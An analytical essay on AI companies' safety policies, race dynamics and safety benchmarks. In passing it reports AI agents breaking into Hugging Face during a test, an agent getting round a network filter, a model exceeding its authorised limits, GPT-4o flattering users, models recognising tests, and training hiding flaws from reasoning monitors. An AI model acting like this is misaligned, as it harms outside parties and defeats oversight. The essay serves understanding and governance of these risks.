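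Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. Anthropic had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The 2023 policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out treating its own models as safer on the grounds that other companies' models were also dangerous, citing the risk of a "race to the bottom".

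### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic's board could always change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic revised the policy several times before removing the pause pledge, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

- In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold margin, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, to give teams time to improve the tests.
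- In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define tests for each level before reaching the one below.
- In May 2025 it narrowed the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop, leaving out employees with privileged access to the systems that handle a model. It began using level 3 safeguards the same month.

GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirms that the pledge to pause survived all of these. But a footnote in the May 2025 version added a new kind of exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The reasoning behind this exception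 was close to the argument that the company had rejected in 2023.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of the industry recommendations is that a developer whose models could greatly accelerate AI research should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will work towards these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

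Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development or release in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models. These models could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

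- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

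A single careless competitor with a comparable model is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises. A lack of information about competitors also releases it, and the company expects this to be common. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop unless it had the safeguards, but version 3.0 requires it to stop only if it has good evidence about its competitors. NRC staff shifted the burden of proof in a similar way before they let Davis-Besse keep running.

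Version 3.0 also added duties for Anthropic, which must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and get explicit approval from both the board and the trust. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which kept the appendix on competitors.

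### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had adopted a framework within a few months of Anthropic's and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold makes existing kinds of severe harm much more likely, and OpenAI must not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development". An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

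The most disputed clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". It may then lower its own requirements in that area, on several conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this
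- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's post announcing the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortens this to "we may adjust our requirements" and then lists the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Decoder noted that the new framework came after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

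The conditions are stricter than the sentence critics quote most suggests, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could also meet the last condition with very few, and only the condition on overall risk would stop it from lowering its safeguards that far. Still, OpenAI's existing requirements stand unless it confirms that a rival has released such a system. Anthropic's footnote of May 2025 was looser in this respect, because a rival only had to be on the verge of reaching a threshold.

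| | If safeguards aren't ready | If a rival takes less care |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at High; halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | May lower its requirements, subject to conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay only with a significant lead, or if all comparable competitors have strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

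### Two companies deciding whether to cut testing

An invented example shows why each company might worry that the other will cut testing short. Two companies are about to release similar models in a market worth $12 billion over the next year. If both test fully, or both cut testing short, each earns $6 billion. If only one cuts testing short, it releases first and earns $9 billion, while the other earns $3 billion.

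Each company that cuts testing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident. An accident would cost each company $20 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation, whichever of them caused it. So when one company cuts testing, it costs each of them $2 billion on average.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A $6bn, B $6bn | A $1bn, B $7bn |
| A cuts testing | A $7bn, B $1bn | A $2bn, B $2bn |

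Company A earns more by cutting testing whatever B does. It earns $7 billion instead of $6 billion if B keeps testing, and $2 billion instead of $1 billion if B cuts it. The same is true of B, so both cut testing and earn $2 billion each, when they could have earned $6 billion each by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because a company that cuts testing gains $3 billion in sales and bears only $2 billion of the expected cost, while its rival loses $5 billion. The table doesn't include harm to the public.

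If A promises to test fully and keeps its word, B still cuts testing and A earns $1 billion instead of $2 billion, but the chance of an accident falls from 20% to 10%. A promise that only one company keeps is costly to that company but can still benefit everyone else a lot. Concluding that it makes the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, requires a further assumption, such as that the careful company's safety research also makes its rivals' models safer, or that its customers move to a more dangerous product.

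Now suppose the companies agree to pause their releases until both have finished testing, and each can check that the other is complying. Each also makes clear that it will stop complying if the other cheats. If they could detect cheating immediately, neither could get the $7 billion, so they would be choosing between $6 billion each and $2 billion each. Slower detection can also deter cheating. If profits arrive evenly over the year, a cheater earns at the $7 billion rate until the other company finds out and at the $2 billion rate afterwards, so cheating is more profitable than complying only if it stays hidden for more than about nine and a half months.

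In AI the agreement would probably need faster checks than that, because a company could use a lead gained by cheating to improve its next model. A third company outside the agreement would also take some of the sales. Verification is useless without a threat to respond to cheating, because a company that only confirms its rival is testing still earns more by cutting its own testing.

The result would also change if cutting testing added more than 15 percentage points to the chance of an accident. A company that cut testing would then face an expected loss greater than the $3 billion it gained in sales, so each company would test fully even without an agreement. A company that comes to believe its models are more dangerous than it had thought may slow down out of self-interest alone.

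### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between any number of teams to build AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance that the winning team's AI doesn't cause a disaster equals that team's s, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

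Teams also differ in their enmity, e, which is how much they mind losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't care which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. This is worthwhile if winning at that level of safety is better than letting the leader win:

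s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

To stay ahead, the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of avoiding disaster is 30% if enmity is 1 and 60% if enmity is 0.5.

The surprising result is about what the teams know. The figures below assume that enmity is 1 and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

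| Number of teams | Chance of avoiding disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Average chance if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. When the teams know they are close, the leader has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. Without any information, they can't react to a close race, and each has some reason to hope it can win without taking such a large risk.

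This is consistent with the two-company example, where information helps. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams learn about one another's capabilities and can't make agreements. The companies in the example learn whether their rival is testing properly and can adjust their own behaviour accordingly. An inspector would provide the more useful kind of information by confirming that a company was keeping to a pause without revealing how capable its models were.

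The model also makes Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead look less generous, since a leader in the model uses its lead for safety even if it cares only about winning and avoiding disaster. The promise may still help, because managers under pressure can forget what is in their company's interest. The model is also crude. It assumes a single winner and a single possible disaster, whereas AI companies have so far released one AI system after another and learned something from each.

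### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies did some of what these models suggest they would avoid. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

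OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both events as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Axios reported that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power required. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

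OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model. It released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI had followed its 2025 framework, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but doesn't specify any itself. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August.

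A longer interruption followed. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of pacing the company's development, and acknowledged that its safety requirements slow releases.

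These decisions were expensive, and they disprove the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, that no company in a race will ever stop alone. They are weaker evidence that a company will stop because it promised to. In each case, something had already gone wrong or tests had shown that it might. A company whose agents break into other businesses can expect lawsuits and investigations, and customers have little use for a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may have decided that the risk to itself had passed the point where caution was in its own interest, like the 15 percentage points in the example. Anthropic was also slowing some of its work at the time, so each company would fall less far behind the other by slowing down.

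OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative of these decisions because the company gave up a planned release and was still holding the model back in November. The company would face a harder test if the danger had not yet embarrassed it, the model worked well, and a rival was already matching the model.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. If the evaluators have enough access, they could provide the verification that the two-company agreement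 needs, but neither chief executive had yet agreed to a joint pause.

Others opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested on 15 September that one wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay shows that a company can be cautious without an agreement, but a pause would cover the leading American developers only if Meta joined it. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it adds little penalty for breaking a promise.

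### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

On an unfavourable reading, Anthropic changed its standard because the standard had begun to constrain it. The company's own account supports part of this reading. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, and that the safeguards it had planned for higher levels might be impossible to implement without collective action. It chose to restructure the policy "*before* we reach these higher levels". The earlier revisions follow a similar pattern. Two months before it needed level 3 safeguards, Anthropic stopped promising to define the next level, and it narrowed the security standard in the month it began to apply it.

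Anthropic relaxed the policy without claiming that its models had turned out to be less dangerous, though new evidence about the hazard would have been a better reason. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. This kind of uncertainty was a reason for a safety margin in 2023, and by 2026 Anthropic was also citing it to explain why the thresholds had failed to persuade other companies and governments to act.

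There is also good evidence for the more favourable reading, that Anthropic replaced a promise no company could keep alone with one it could. The company met the level 3 standard, at what it called a reasonable cost, so it didn't abandon the policy the first time it became inconvenient. It had raised the problem of careless competitors by May 2025, at least nine months before it dropped the pledge. It also considered keeping the pledge but defining the higher levels so loosely that it would never have to pause, and rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Anthropic has kept the old versions of the policy available, so outsiders can see what changed.

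However, "no company could keep it alone" can mean either that a company can't provide the safeguards or that pausing alone would hurt it too much. Some of the safeguards may be out of reach. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible". But the 2023 pledge covered that situation, since it required a pause whenever Anthropic couldn't provide the safeguards. Anthropic could have paused, as any company can stop training a model, but it concluded that doing so alone would hurt it too much and might do no good.

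Whether one company's restraint reduces the overall risk depends on the type of risk. Suppose five companies have models that could help a terrorist make a weapon. If one of them adds excellent safeguards, the terrorist can use another company's model, so the overall risk barely changes. In this case, the argument in both companies' policies is strong. Now suppose that each company's models have a 2% chance a year of escaping control and causing a disaster, independently of the others. The total risk is about 9.6% a year. If one company stops, the total falls to about 7.8%, a reduction of nearly a fifth even though the other four continue.

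The incidents of 2026 were mostly of the second type, in which a company's own systems did something it hadn't authorised. Anthropic's collective-action argument is much weaker for these, unless Anthropic can show that its work makes other developers' systems safer. OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Taken seriously, that condition should rule out lowering its protections against its own models misbehaving.

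Both readings are probably partly right. Anthropic's argument about competitors is sound for some risks, and its openness about the change counts in its favour. But competitors already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and rejected a version of the same argument. The main changes by 2026 were that the models were closer to the thresholds, the higher safeguards looked harder to achieve, and the American government had become less interested in regulation. Only the last of these made a promise to pause even if competitors did not less useful to the public, while the other two made the promise harder to keep.

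Some governments have begun to turn these policies into legal duties. California, New York and the European Union now have rules requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, though New York's don't take effect until 2027. California also requires developers to follow what they publish. But the companies still choose most of the content, and a penalty for breaking a promise gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents for these legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and noted that its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can still mostly decide whether to keep those practices, as Anthropic can with its remaining promises to delay.

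## Safety tests as release criteria at AI developers

The frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic rely on safety tests, which can miss a problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

### How a flattering model passed

The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them wanted personal advice.

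OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

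In an invented example of how harmless changes can add up, a user asks about a plan to put their savings into a doubtful business. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal, and a flattering one scores 6. Users would rate the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

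Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight on approval can together make the flattering answer score higher than the honest one, so that training favours flattery, even if neither change would do so alone.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it had also just added to training. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check on the effects of training on that feedback.

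Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its researchers were studying related problems.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". BP executives had also given a good figure more weight than warnings from people close to the work, but the warnings at Texas City were far more specific. OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that it knowingly put growth ahead of safety. The company had a commercial reason to trust a measure of how much users liked its product, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone understood the danger.

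By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Previously, the safety tests that could stop a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts were mainly used to track progress. The company promised to treat bad behaviour of any kind as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy. These changes address what went wrong in April. The rule about testers' judgement will be the hardest to keep, because a manager with a launch date has to accept a vague objection despite favourable numbers.

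### From a score to a decision

A typical safety test, or benchmark, gives a model a fixed set of prompts. A person, a simple rule or another model grades each response, and the score might be the share of harmful requests the tested model refused. To use that score in a release decision, a company has to infer that the model would respond similarly to other prompts and behave the same way in real use, and that the remaining failures would do little harm.

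A perfect test score is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it looks. If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, since a model with that failure rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. If it received a million such requests a week, it would answer about 3,000.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already understood, using prompts fixed in advance. The GPT-4o update failed in a way that no release test covered, so a better score on the existing tests would have made no difference. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

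Yu and colleagues propose connecting scores with real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real queries in one collection, so it would answer about 1 such request in every 100,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.9% of queries, so it would answer about 900 per 100,000. The paper's table gives about 120, which doesn't match its formula. The two refusal rates are 13 percentage points apart, but the numbers of answered requests differ by a factor of about 800. The calculation treats every answer as equally harmful, although one answer about self-harm may do far more damage than many about sex.

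A company hopes its model will score low on tests of the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks cover. A low score may mean that the model can't help someone make a weapon, or that the testers failed to bring out its full ability.

### Safetywashing

A benchmark labelled "safety" can also mostly measure something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely scores on common safety benchmarks track a model's capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

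The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model one capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

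| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
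| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first three benchmarks in the table were hardly distinct from tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A company could improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, which would probably also know more about weapons.

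A safety test's formula can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. INPO's index has a flaw similar to the Brier score's because it also rewards plants for time online.

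Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing comes about. People assume that work by a safety team must be about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. None of these requires anyone to lie. Asking developers to use a benchmark properly doesn't always help. One bias test included a set of questions only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported the results as a safety measure.

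A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that gives accurate medical advice is safer for a patient than one that doesn't, even if the accuracy comes entirely from greater capability. Ren and colleagues argue that such improvements will come anyway, so they are poor evidence that a company has worked on safety. The figure of "around half" also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and the study left out several areas of safety that had no established benchmarks.

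The sycophancy result should have worried developers because it suggested, nine months before the GPT-4o update, that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

### What later studies found

Most of the later studies have measured how models behave, and they have generally found that greater capability brings little extra safety. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and users' ratings of their general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

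These results are consistent with the 2024 study, which found much the same difference between tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour. They suggest that researchers have become better at designing benchmarks that a company can't pass merely by building a stronger model. Some problems may even get worse as models become more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, cites preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack, or that they misbehave more when working alone.

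A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a bad measure of safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labelled everything unsafe would catch 100% of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives

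F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, scores models by how much of a harmful task they complete. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did poorly on science questions, scored as the safest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across three benchmarks. Some of its apparent safety may be incompetence, because a model that tries and fails gets the same score as one that refuses.

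Wang and colleagues also found that these correlations can be unstable. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.76 when they used F1. When they used the share of safe records labelled correctly, it was 0.85 across their first nine models but only 0.16 across 20. Ren and colleagues' figures for individual benchmarks, based on 26 chat models, are probably less certain than their decimal places suggest.

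A company could also choose whichever benchmark its model does best on. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models on a range of severe risks, and no model came first on more than two of them. A developer that reports only one score tells buyers little about the model's other risks.

### Less time to test

In April 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas GPT-4 had been tested for six months. People involved described the testing of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, as less thorough and short of resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

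The newspaper's report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, not a single source, but readers can't check what they saw. OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is a reasonable partial defence, because a computer can run a fixed benchmark overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how many tests a company ran. But fixed benchmarks mostly cover known risks, and people need time to notice that a model seems slightly off and work out why. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors, which is also why the company in the two-company example cuts testing short.

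Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, had made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that products had taken priority over safety.

Developers have also published some test results late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and didn't publish a report until August. A company may have run the tests anyway, but without a report, outsiders can't look for gaps in them while people are starting to use the model.

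OpenAI published safety reports for big launches but treated the GPT-4o update as a small one and gave little information about what had changed. It has since promised to describe the known limitations of smaller updates too.

### Grading the developers

With so little direct access, outsiders have tried to grade the companies on what they disclose. The best-known attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose July edition grades nine developers from A+ to F. Seven outside reviewers assessed them on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent the companies a survey. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the final grades are averages of the reviewers' judgements, and the evidence stops at 3 June 2026.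 The grades therefore don't take into account the break-in at Hugging Face a month later.

Anthropic came first with a C+. The table compares the best grade in each area with the best grade in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Area | Best grade, December 2025 | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B− |
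| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ |

The best grade fell only in the two areas most closely connected with testing and reporting. The changes are small, though, and the institute had altered some of what it measured, for example by increasing the number of indicators for current harms from seven to nine.

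Mistral, the French developer that came last, told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for safeguards that only work while a company controls access to its model, but a developer of open models can still test them before release and publish the results. It has more reason to do so than a developer of closed models, because it can't withdraw a model the way OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update.

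Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. xAI had answered a year earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A company that doesn't respond gives the reviewers less information and may get a lower grade than its practices deserve.

The institute is a campaign group, and its priorities also affect which areas it grades. No company received better than a D+ for existential safety, so a reader who thinks that risk is remote would rate the industry higher, and one who thinks it is urgent might ignore Anthropic's C+. The more serious limitation is that the reviewers work from documents, so they can grade what a company has written about its testing but not how well it tested. Publishing more would be useful, but a developer could raise its grade that way without making any model safer.

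Little money now depends on the index. If large customers or insurers started using the grades, the NRC's objection to paying utilities for SALP scores would apply here too, because companies would have a reason to be less frank with reviewers.

### Tests that models recognise, and tests that do harm

A test is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it can then behave differently. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warned that models may do this more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In an older example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution properly only while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, whereas an AI model may change its behaviour without anyone intending it to.

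A safety test can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes a study, published in November 2026, in which OpenAI compared six models' behaviour on one safety test with their behaviour in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The researchers cautioned that the match between the test and the real tasks was approximate and that six models was a small sample. Still, a company can't assume that a model's behaviour in real use will always be better, or always worse, than its test score suggests.

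OpenAI now describes fixed tests as one of three kinds of evidence, alongside monitoring models in use and having other AI agents search for failures. Each covers a weakness in the others. Monitoring shows how a model behaves in real work, but only after somebody has started using it. The agents can find failures that nobody had thought to test for, but their searches reveal little about how common those failures are.

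Tests meant to measure danger can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company. According to Business Standard, OpenAI reported that its models had become focused on solving the test and had tried to get information about it. The score had become the agents' target, as in Goodhart's law.

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. People tend to think of a test as a precaution and may guard it less carefully than the operation it is meant to protect. A test of a dangerous model needs its own risk assessment and someone outside the testing team with the authority to stop it. Release schedules make this harder because testing is often the last step before a finished model is launched.

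The tests can still be useful. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from internal tests, and it could hardly have found an easier way to learn about the model's behaviour.

### Keeping a measure out of training

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can monitor this reasoning, as well as the answer, for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. The reasoning is useful for this only as long as it reflects what the model is doing.

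OpenAI says it hides a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its responses in training. If the graders penalised reasoning that looked bad, training would favour models whose reasoning looked good. Some of those models would have stopped misbehaving, but others would misbehave as before and show less sign of it in their reasoning. OpenAI is trying to keep a diagnostic measure from becoming a target, as the NRC wanted to do with its SALP reviews.

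A company that follows this practice gives up a signal that might correct some bad behaviour. A hypothetical example shows why that can be worthwhile. A developer trains 100 models, 10 of which have a serious flaw, and its monitor detects eight of those 10.

| What the developer does with the eight | Models released | Flawed models among them | Warnings still showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 92 | 2 (2.2%) | 0 |
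| Retrains them until the warnings stop, which fixes four and hides the flaw in four | 100 | 6 (6%) | 0 |

The monitor detects nothing wrong in either case, but the second set of models is nearly three times as likely to contain a flaw. Retraining would still be better than releasing all ten flawed models, so the result depends on how often retraining removes a flaw and how often it only hides one. Developers don't have reliable figures for these rates.

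The example also shows a limit to OpenAI's practice of hiding the reasoning from automated graders. Staff can still read it, adjust the training and try again until the warnings disappear, which puts some of the same pressure on the measure, though more slowly. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could have the same problem if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes.

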